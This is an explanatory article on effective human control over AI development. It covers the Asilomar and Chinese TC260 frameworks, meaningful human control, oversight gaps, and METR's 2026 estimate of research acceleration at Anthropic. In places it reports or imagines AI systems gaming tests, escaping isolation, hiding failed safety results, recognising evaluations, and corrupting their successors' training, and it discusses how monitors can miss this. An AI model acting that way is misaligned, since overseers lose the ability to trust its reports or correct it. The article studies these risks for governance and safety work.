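# Effective human control over AI development, with proportionality and early warning as guides

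## The three principles and the terms they use

Effective human control over AI development is a principle in AI governance, the mix of laws, technical standards, company policies and international agreements through which people try to steer artificial intelligence. It concerns how new AI models are made rather than how the public uses finished ones. Two older ideas, proportionality and precaution, guide how people apply it. Courts and regulators use proportionality to weigh a measure against its purpose. Precaution is best known from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment and the stricter Wingspread Statement of 1998.

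The principle has become more pressing as AI systems take on some of the work of building AI. TC260, the national committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, says in the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that models and algorithms already show a self-accelerating tendency to improve themselves. The preface calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of that process will escape human foresight and control.

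### The terms

AI development means the research, training, testing and internal use that produce new AI models. A company that trains a model, tests it for dangerous abilities and then uses it to write code for its own engineers is developing AI at every step, even if it never releases the model to customers. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far, so a frontier model of two years ago may be an ordinary one now.

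Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people, but definitions differ. A developer who requires only that a system match a typical office worker on written tasks will announce AGI sooner than one who requires the judgement of an experienced lawyer or engineer over months of work. A promise tied to reaching AGI could therefore take effect in different years, or never, depending on who wrote the definition. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly all intellectual work, and there are current proposals to ban or slow its development.

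Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system does the research that produces a more capable system, which then does the next round of research. The loop is partial while people still choose the questions, check the results or approve the training of the next model, and full when no human takes part.

The loop's speed depends on how much each generation shortens the work of producing the next. Suppose the first new generation takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The first four gaps are then twelve, six, three and one and a half months, and even an endless series of generations would fit within two years. A two-month safety review fits into the first three gaps but not the fourth. If chip shortages or slow experiments keep every gap at twelve months, the same review fits every time.

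Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's Politburo on AI, warned at the 2025 World AI Conference that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference. Loss of control means that no person or institution can correct or stop what AI systems do, or that AI development continues against the decisions of those responsible for it.

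### Why control over development differs from control over use

Controls on use apply only after a product is released. A regulator can forbid a medical chatbot, a seller can turn away a customer, and a court can award damages to someone a product has hurt. Development decisions come earlier and involve far fewer people. They include what to train, how much computing power to use, which tests to run, and how much of the firm's own work to give to the model.

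Models can also cause harm before release. TC260 cites industry reports of models that exploited flaws in their test environments to raise their scores, broke out of isolation and intruded into real outside systems. A law that applies only once a product is sold does not cover such cases. Later controls also cannot always undo an earlier decision. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training, anyone can copy them. TC260 lists the inability to repair every copy with an update among the weaknesses of such open models.

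Development and use overlap when a developer uses its own model internally. Such use belongs with development because it contributes to the next model. METR (2025), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, avoids having to separate the two in a sample safety framework for companies by covering every model that a firm develops, puts on the market or uses. TC260 instead wrote one set of guidelines for research and development and others for deployment, operation and use.

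### The principles and their roles

Each of the three principles fits into a sentence.

- People must keep the ability to understand, direct, stop and reverse AI development in time, and must answer for how they use that ability.
- The benefits of a step in AI development must justify its risks, and a restriction on AI development must be no heavier than its aim requires.
- People should settle in advance which measured signs of danger will trigger a response, and choose responses that they can complete before the harm arrives.

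The aim is to preserve effective human control. Proportionality guides how much risk people may accept, either for the sake of that control or despite it, and how much restriction they may impose. Early warning guides timing and makes precaution practical, because people act on a sign they agreed on beforehand, without waiting for complete proof. Meeting one principle does not ensure that the others are met. For example, a developer can firmly control a project whose risks no benefit would justify, and a government can weigh benefits and risks carefully but still act too late because nobody was measuring what mattered.

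Proportionality requires that a development's benefits justify its risks and that restrictions be no heavier than necessary. These requirements can conflict. The first protects people whom the development might harm, while the second protects developers and the people who would gain from their work. Anyone who calls a policy "proportionate" should say which requirement it meets. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the ethics of AI also lists proportionality among its principles.

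### The Asilomar Risks Principle, 2017

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered researchers at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss precautions for recombinant DNA. The institute published the resulting 23 principles as the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). It reports that at least 90% of the participants supported each one.

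Under number 21, the Risks Principle, risks from AI systems, especially catastrophic ones, "must be subject to planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact". Under number 16, humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems. It does not mention the ability to take a delegated decision back, which has since become a large part of what control means. Number 22 calls for strict safety and control measures on systems designed to improve or copy themselves recursively in a way that could lead to rapid growth. The list thus includes control and a form of proportionality but not early warning, although number 19 gives a reason to want it by advising against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI capability.

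More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers have signed the principles, but no court or agency can enforce them.

The word "commensurate" in the Risks Principle soon raised questions. *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017) collected comments on the principle from six researchers and philosophers. Patrick Lin, of California Polytechnic State University, agreed with it in general but asked whether the effort should be commensurate with the probability of the harm, its size, or the product of the two. His example was a danger to everyone on Earth with a probability of 0.000001 percent, which would rank very low by probability but near the top by possible damage. With eight billion people, the product is 80 expected deaths. Including the future generations who would never live can make the product large enough to outweigh almost anything else, and Lin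 feared that such numbers would break the calculation.

Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained instead that the principle leaves out tractability. He thought attention should depend on how useful it is expected to be, not on the size of the risk. If ten researchers could halve a small risk but barely reduce a large one, they should work on the small one. He also pointed out that the principle does not include the claim that people should avoid actions with an appreciable existential risk whenever possible.

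That omission is the more serious one for AI development. The Risks Principle scales effort to risk but does not set a level of risk at which a developer should stop. A company could do all the planning and mitigation the principle requires and still go ahead with a project whose remaining danger no benefit would justify.

### China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, 2025

Eight years after a conference produced the Asilomar list, similar ideas appeared in a document from a state body. On 15 September 2025, TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that a new appendix calls for a human control system "at critical stages" of AI systems,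 so that humans keep the final decision-making authority. For extreme situations, the framework proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control" to halt a system quickly. These measures go a step beyond the Asilomar wording, since under version 2.0 people who delegate a decision should also be able to interrupt what follows.

Version 2.0 also added a governance principle, absent from version 1.0 (2024), on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, read this as a change of aim from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control. The drafters did not rule out that AI might one day suddenly become much more intelligent, acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself and compete with humanity for control.

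By version 3.0, which TC260 released on 14 September 2026, all three ideas appear in one official text. The text calls for grading risks and matching measures to the grade; for technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response; and for keeping AI under human control at all times. The same page of principles makes promoting AI innovation the first priority.

Sheehan and Singer, however, judge that China gives more weight to AI's opportunities than to its risks, in both rhetoric and practice. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank has ranked loss of control over AGI as a medium-to-low governance priority because it considers this unlikely in the near term.

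None of the three versions is law. The official announcement of version 2.0, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, describes it as a technical document. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 is not mandatory but serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow. A Chinese company doesn't break the law just by ignoring it, but the authorities may still care.

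### Principles and rules

A rule states in advance what someone must do and under which conditions, so two honest inspectors who agree on the facts should agree on whether a company has kept it. A principle gives a reason that people must weigh, often against other reasons, and honest inspectors may weigh it differently. "Humans retain final authority" is a principle. A rule based on it would be "No training run above a stated size begins until a named officer has signed for it and has shown, in a drill that month, that she can halt it."

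Rules are easier to enforce and plan around than principles. But they become outdated quickly in a fast-moving field, and a company can comply with a rule while defeating its purpose. Principles cover cases that nobody foresaw, but they leave much to the judgment of whoever applies them, which in AI development is usually the developer.

The Chinese frameworks show how principles can turn into standards. TC260 published a draft plan for AI safety standards four months after version 1.0, and standards for labelling AI-generated content took effect within the following nine months. An inspector can check whether a video carries the required label. Sheehan and Singer report that ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, version 2.0 grades risks on five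 levels, from low to extremely serious, based on the application, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use.

Two of those three factors describe use. A model still in training has not reached the public and has no application, so it might receive a low grade however capable its developer expects it to become. The standard could avoid this by treating the developer's own research as an application. Otherwise, the principle may be sound, but the rule based on it will leave out almost all AI development.

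The EU has gone further towards binding rules with its AI Act, which places legal obligations on providers of the most advanced models on the European market. A chapter of an accompanying code specifies one way to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Company policies fall in between. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that have published policies for keeping severe risks at an acceptable level. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. A policy may contain exact thresholds, as a set of rules would, but the company can change it.

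### A case for testing the principles

A developer has deployed a frontier model and wants to start training the next one. The developer expects the new model to do most of the research for its successor by proposing experiments, writing the code, running the tests and ranking the results. A few dozen employees would approve the main steps, so the self-improvement would be partial. The directors point to faster medical research and to a rival a few months behind. The safety staff reply that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and that every forecast of its abilities is based on older, weaker models. No law forbids the training run.

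The 2017 and 2025 texts leave much of this case unsettled. The Asilomar principle on recursive self-improvement covers systems "designed to" improve themselves, and the directors can argue that they designed this one to assist researchers. If the principle does apply, it requires "strict" measures but lets the developer decide what counts as strict. The employees' approvals would formally meet the Chinese call for final human authority. Whether they would meet it in substance depends on whether the employees can follow the research they are approving and whether one employee's refusal would stop anything.

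Effective human control depends on who could halt the training run, how quickly they could do it, and how well they understand the model's work. Proportionality requires the developer to show that the expected benefits justify the risks, including risks to people who have no say in the decision. It also requires anyone who wants to block the run to show that a lighter restriction would not be enough. Early warning requires the parties to name a measurement, a level at which training halts, and a response that they can finish before the successor model exists.

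The developer also loses more the later it stops. Before the run begins, a refusal delays the developer and may end its lead over the rival. Halfway through, stopping also wastes the computing power already used. Once the new model does most of the company's research, switching it off halts most of that research too.

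## What effective human control over AI development requires

The developer in the example could appoint a safety officer, give her the formal power to halt the training run, and still have no control over it. She might not understand what the model is doing, or her order might take effect only after the run has finished. People have effective control over a course of AI development when six conditions hold together:

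- People know what they are building.
- Someone has the authority to stop it.
- The stop works.
- There is time to use it.
- People's information does not rest only on the AI's own reports.
- Someone answers for the decision.

Control can fail when any one of these requirements is not met. The cases below are hypothetical unless they name a source, and most involve the same developer.

### The conditions one by one

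Suppose a model proposes a change to its successor's training data that will make the successor better at guessing when people are testing it. The logs are complete, and an officer has a month in which she can halt the run. But nobody on the staff can tell from the logs what the change does, so nobody asks her to act.

Some researchers already describe a milder form of this. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more, and an Anthropic employee who described days when everything breaks and they have no idea what they have been doing. These two accounts don't show how common the experience is.

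Bodkin and colleagues propose a test of whether the people responsible for a piece of research know enough about it. An independent auditor picks the research, and they explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. They must thoroughly understand its design, what the code does and how they carried out the work, but they need only a good familiarity with the findings. They need not explain the inner causes of a model's behaviour any better than the field as a whole can. A team may share the knowledge, as long as at least one responsible person understands each key aspect. If the team fails, it pauses the work and any release that depends on it until it has corrected the failure.

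Effective control requires that someone have the authority to act on what the staff know. Suppose the staff understand the change to the training data and want to stop, but the company's rules don't give anyone the power to halt a run once it has begun. The engineers ask the head of research, who thinks the decision belongs to the chief executive. The chief executive thinks it belongs to the board's safety committee, but the committee can only advise, so the run finishes on schedule.

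Even if one officer has clear authority to halt a training run, her order may not stop it. The software that manages the company's computers may treat the halt as a crash and restart the run from the last saved copy, as it was designed to do after a crash. A stop also has to reach every copy of the model and every task the model has started elsewhere. The company can only find out whether a stop works by testing it, ideally before an emergency.

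Effective control requires enough time for review. If the run takes six days and a proper review takes ten, the officer has a working switch and the right to use it, but the review ends four days too late for her to stop the run. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in partly automated cars, whose drivers may not have enough time to react when the automation hands back control.

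Staff who are expert, attentive and free to act may still see only what the model passes on to them. The model might run the safety tests, discard the failures as faulty tests and write a clear summary of the rest, when anyone who had seen the raw results would have stopped the run. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety research organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) describe how far companies now depend on AI for such information. On their reading of Anthropic's reports, AI monitors there flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, after software has filtered and summarised the flags. People therefore need some information that bypasses the AI, such as raw records it cannot alter and samples they draw themselves.

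In the final case, there is no technical fault, but a committee approves training runs by secret ballot and keeps no record of its reasons. One member doubts the safety tests. She owns shares in the company, so a delay would cost her money, and nobody could ask her to explain a wrong approval. She votes to go ahead. Answerability matters here because she would have acted differently if she had expected to explain her vote. Experiments by Mosier and colleagues in 1996, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, support this. People who saw themselves as accountable for a decision checked more and showed less automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

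### Tracking and tracing

The idea that human control requires more than a person's presence comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into that debate in 2013. According to Abbink and colleagues, the phrase rested on the premises that it is wrong to let machines use force without human control and that some human control is too poor to count. The standard example of poor control is a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer gives the signal, without understanding the situation.

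Governments took up the phrase "meaningful human control" before anyone had worked out what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to give lawmakers and engineers a theory they could use. They were especially worried about what ethicists call a responsibility gap. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians by mistake, the programmer, the commander and the operator may each have had too little control to be blamed fairly.

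Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven began with John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with a severe phobia doesn't meet the first requirement, because they may see a good reason to go outside and still be unable to go. Someone who has been brainwashed doesn't meet the second, because they respond to somebody else's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the process to include the machines through which people act, and derived two necessary conditions for human control.

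Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, including in situations that have not come up yet. A system can get good results without meeting this condition. For example, one program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and made no mistakes on new pictures. But most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the program had learned to detect snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

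The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but think its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The weapon is then outside meaningful human control, even though nobody intends to misuse it.

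That case adds a seventh requirement, that at least one person both understands the model and is accountable for decisions about it. If a developer's researchers understand the model but only its directors are accountable for it, the company as a whole has both knowledge and accountability, but nobody accountable for the decision knows enough to make it well.

The theory doesn't require anyone to be present at the moment of action. A commander who understands a weapon and limits where it may operate can still control what it does hours later. Control also doesn't make an action good. A commander who carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon they know cannot follow the laws of war meets both conditions and is guilty of the attack. Other writers use the phrase differently, and Liu and Xu (*Human-controllable AI*, 2025) report that it has no universally accepted definition and is not yet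 part of international humanitarian law.

### The US-China understanding on military decisions

Governments are still making promises of this kind about the use of AI. The day after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than Xi's 2024 understanding with Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to fire nuclear weapons, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

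The public evidence for the understanding is thin. VOA reports that neither side put it in a written statement after the talks. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it does not mention military decisions. In March, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman had similarly said that weapon systems "must be put under human control", according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

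"Involved" is a weak word, because it describes even a person who presses the "fire" button at a computer's signal. Bessent's wording does not cover what the person must know, how long they have to think, or where their information comes from. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless there are clear limits on which decisions people must make themselves.

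Even a much stricter version would cover only how AI is used. A company in either country could hand all its research to AI next month without breaking the understanding, so long as a human took part in launching any military operation. Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with the two countries' competition over AI.

### From a weapon to a research process

Tracking and tracing need some changes before they fit AI development. A commander can ask what a weapon does because it already exists. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reproduce a list of questions that a general should settle first, including how accurate the weapon is, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether the staff could switch it off at once. These questions are hard, but someone can answer them by testing the weapon. As the developer's safety staff objected, no one can test a model before it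 is trained. The people in charge have to build up their understanding as the work goes on, and they need the authority to stop it at any point, not just to approve it at the start.

An attack also has a recognisable moment of decision, whereas a new model results from thousands of small choices about code, data and experiments. Asking who made each choice would be unworkable, so Bodkin and colleagues hold people accountable for whole "contributions", such as a finished experiment or a change in the training method. One contribution may include hundreds of code changes, and whoever directed the work and accepted its results is accountable for all of it, however much the AI did.

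An AI system that helps to build its successor can also pass on its faults, whereas a fault in one missile does not alter the design of the next. Pistillo and colleagues call the worst form of this a "misalignment cycle", in which an AI system with the wrong aims influences the training of the next system, or spoils the tests that would have exposed the fault, and each generation is more capable than the last. They present the cycle as a risk and do not claim that one has happened. If such a cycle is possible, the developer may need not only to halt the current training run but also to restart from the last model it has good reason to trust, so it must keep that model and the records of how it was made.

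Another question is whose reasons the process should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave this open in their definition because the answer depends on the setting. For self-driving cars, they point to the traffic rules that public authorities set. AI research has few such rules, so by default it tracks the developer's wishes, and it could do so perfectly without taking account of anyone else who bears the risk. Abbink and colleagues find two ideals in meaningful human control. Individuals should keep control and responsibility within a complex technical system, and society should keep some control over the development of technology. The debate on weapons has mostly been about the first ideal, but AI development needs both.

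### Oversight, approval and alignment

Human oversight, in which a person watches a process and can step in, is part of control. Control also includes deciding whether to start the process, what its goal should be, and whether to undo its results. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight as one safety layer in a larger system for managing risk, because overseers cannot deal with every risk.

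*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) repeats four requirements from earlier work for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control, and fitting intentions, meaning a willingness to do the job attentively. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) finds several of these in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, under which the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop it, and must stay aware of automation bias. Even an overseer who meets all four requirements can be ineffective if her company gives her far more work than she can do.

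A person who merely approves decisions may provide no oversight. Engineers say that a person is "in the loop" if no decision takes effect without her, and "on the loop" if she watches and can step in. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that someone who rubber-stamps every output is in the loop but gives no meaningful oversight, so an attentive person on the loop may protect people better. Bodkin and colleagues call approving AI-written work without understanding it "meaningless". Pistillo and colleagues quote a frontier company's admission that its teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

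Alignment is a property of an AI system, which has it if its aims are right, while control is a relation between people and the system. Either can exist without the other. An AI system with excellent aims might run a company's research so well that nobody could correct it, and people would then be safe only as long as its aims stayed good. Engineers might also prevent a badly aligned system from doing harm by confining it, watching it closely and keeping the ability to switch it off.

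According to Pistillo and colleagues, developers cannot prove that a system is aligned, though they might need less control over it if they could. Standard tests recently failed to distinguish models in ordinary use from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, and models are getting better at recognising tests. Until the tests improve, control has to cover the possibility that a system's aims are wrong.

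### Automation bias and the limits of review

Most of the six conditions depend on people checking the AI's work with some care, and there are reasons to doubt that they will keep doing so. Shen and Tamkin ran randomised experiments in 2026 with software developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. Bodkin and colleagues report that, on average, AI use impaired the developers' understanding of concepts and their ability to read code and find faults, and did not make them significantly faster. Bodkin and colleagues also studied leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that code output had grown while reviewers made fewer comments per line, and far fewer still on code from automated accounts.

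Neither study measures automation bias directly. Shen and Tamkin tested learners rather than experienced reviewers, and a reviewer may write fewer comments because the code has improved. The experiments by Mosier and colleagues come closer to measuring it, but they are thirty years old and involved much simpler machines. These findings make it plausible that reviewers who rely on AI become worse at catching its mistakes, but they do not show how many mistakes a frontier developer's reviewers miss.

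Even reviewers who never make mistakes have limited time. Suppose an AI system submits 200,000 code changes in a month, 20 of which are harmful, and the developer's reviewers can read 20,000. If they choose at random, they will read an average of 2 harmful changes and leave 18 unread. In about one month in eight, they won't read any of the harmful changes. If automation bias also leads them to approve half of the harmful changes they do read, an average of 19 of the 20 will get through.

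*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) calls this shortfall the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight a research process needs and the oversight it gets. If every change needs a human reader, the gap here is 180,000 changes a month. Doubling the number of reviewers would still leave an average of 16 harmful changes unread. Slowing the AI to 20,000 changes a month would close the gap, but the developer would lose nine-tenths of the output.

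Developers usually prefer to have another AI system choose which changes people read. Suppose this monitor ranks all the changes and puts 18 of the 20 harmful ones among the 20,000 most suspicious. The same reviewers would then miss 2 harmful changes instead of 18. But nobody can easily check how many harmful changes the monitor caught. Harmful changes are so rare that if people read a random 2,000 of the changes the monitor had passed, they would usually find nothing wrong, whether it had missed 2 harmful changes or all 20.

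Planting known faults works better. The developer could insert 100 harmful changes and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches 90, it probably catches about 18 of the 20 real ones. This estimate holds only if the planted faults resemble real ones and the monitor cannot detect that it is being tested. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal, oversight red-teaming, in which a company directs an AI system to undermine the company's research and checks whether the usual safeguards detect this.

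### An obedient system that nobody understands

A company could have an AI system that follows every order and stops as soon as anyone tells it to. The company could also have named an officer with full authority over the system, tested the off switch, allowed plenty of time for decisions, and kept raw records that the system cannot alter. If the system did brilliant research by methods that no human can follow, the company would lack only the knowledge it needs for effective control.

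This system does whatever people want, but that is not enough to give the company control over it, because the company has no independent way to check it. People often rely on things they don't understand, but they can still check them in other ways. A health minister cannot check the chemistry of a vaccine but can ask a second chemist. Nobody can fully explain why today's models behave as they do, but a research team can at least know what it trained a model to do, on which data, and with what results.

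When the company asks for a successor, the system delivers a design that passes every test the staff can think of. Nobody can tell from the design whether the successor will obey as well as the old system, and asking the old system only produces another report from an AI. The staff can stop the research, but they have no way of knowing when they should. They have little control over where the research leads, so the company fails the test of effective control over AI development.

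The conclusion would be different for some narrower tasks. If the system produces a mathematical proof, a simple and well-understood program can check every step, so people can rely on the proof without understanding how the system found it. Tracing requires only that someone be able to understand what a system can do and what effects it may have, and being able to verify a result independently helps greatly with that. People cannot yet verify a new AI model in this way.

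### Companies that control their models but not the race

Suppose three companies meet all six conditions. Each understands its models, can stop its own research in an afternoon, and has directors who answer for their decisions. All three would like everyone to spend an extra three months on safety tests, but none does so alone because it would fall three months behind the others.

The pressure to drop human review grows as AI does more of the work. If a research cycle takes eight weeks of work and two of human review, dropping the review would save a fifth of the time. Once AI does the eight weeks of work in one, dropping the review would cut the cycle from three weeks to one, so the review has become the main thing slowing the company down. Pistillo and colleagues make this argument in general terms, and they add that companies expect an early lead to grow into a lasting one once models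 help to build their successors. A director who insists on human review is then risking, or believes she is risking, the company's future.

Most of the conditions for human control fail for AI development as a whole, even though no single director has lost control of anything. No company knows what its rivals are building or has the authority to order them to stop, and a halt at one company does not stop the others. No one is accountable for the overall pace of development because it was not anyone's decision.

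Nobody controls the pace of most industries, and competition usually serves the public well when a company that cuts corners bears the consequences, or when others can repair the damage. Competition is less reassuring if one company's mistake could harm everyone, including companies that were careful. A government could control the pace of AI development within its own borders, but a race between countries would need an agreement between them. VOA reports that Trump has declared the United States opposed to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

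## How far AI development was under human control in 2026

In 2026, people at the leading AI companies still set research priorities and decided when to train the next model. AI systems took over a fast-growing share of the work between those decisions, and outsiders could check little of what the companies said about that work. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data for eleven weeks and then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

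### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic claims that its Claude models write more than 80 percent of the code the company merges into its shared codebase, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because counting lines measures quantity rather than quality. Nobody outside Anthropic has audited the numbers, which it published days after filing to go public.

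In July, METR (2026) estimated how much an eightfold increase in code would raise total research output. It assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and that AI helps only with coding. One of its models was the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula for combining different kinds of work. If researchers spent half their time on code before AI, the formula multiplies their total output by the square root of the increase in code, so eight times the code gives about 2.8 times the research. Research output more than doubled in every model METR tried. But if AI-written code takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and the formula gives only twice the research. If it takes three times as many lines, the formula gives about 1.6 times the research.

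In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. This estimate addresses who directs the research, which a count of code doesn't show. Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure depends partly on AI judgments of AI work. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it fully by the end of that year. Half a year of data is weak support for such a forecast, particularly because the last tasks to pass to AI may be the hardest.

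OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. That figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 26 percent, because OpenAI counted tasks that needed help and Anthropic rated who was leading. Both companies described people as directing the work, but neither figure shows how well those people understood what they were directing.

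### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff studied test scores for released and unreleased Claude models, records of computing power and staffing, and Anthropic's own surveys and analyses. They also interviewed about 15 employees. The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies mainly on an Anthropic index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number.

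METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering the rest of the evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

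METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast transcript, adds that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted. METR tentatively estimates that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8, and the pace would have reached 1.2 without it.

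*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4 when models from other labs are included, so the doubling may not extend to the whole industry. The result also depends on models that the public cannot use, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that one unusually strong model had caused a single jump and the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

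METR also says it may have overestimated, because the index favours tasks with answers that a person or program can verify, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Anthropic reports gains on vaguer work too, with Claude succeeding at 76 percent of the company's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. But even a badly specified coding task is easier to judge than the choice of what to research next. METR might also have underestimated, since some growth rates had risen again recently and the index has sometimes lagged behind what models can do in practice.

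In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. This is the most dramatic number in the report and the least reliable. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because respondents had put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. For example, an engineer who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the computers to run it.

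### What Anthropic said about its own pace

Anthropic had given the public a lower figure in its August Risk Report. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said that AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet double its speed. It had become less confident of this because models were scoring so high on its most concrete tests that the tests could no longer measure further gains.

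METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR derived a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

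In September, Anthropic's published estimate of the speed-up was still compatible with no lasting doubling. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document released with it, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR attributes the gap between 1.7 and its own estimate of 1.9 to having used data from newer, unreleased models.

Anthropic and METR disagree partly because they measured different things. In August, Anthropic compared its research speed with what it would have been without AI. METR's headline figure compares Anthropic's progress with its own past and includes every cause. On METR's numbers, a company that would have reached 1.2 times its past pace without AI, and reached 2 times with it, has gained a factor of about 1.7 from AI. Anthropic could then be right that AI had not doubled its research speed, while METR was right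 that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast. This doesn't excuse the August report, in which Anthropic told readers "less than two" while privately thinking that more than two was plausible.

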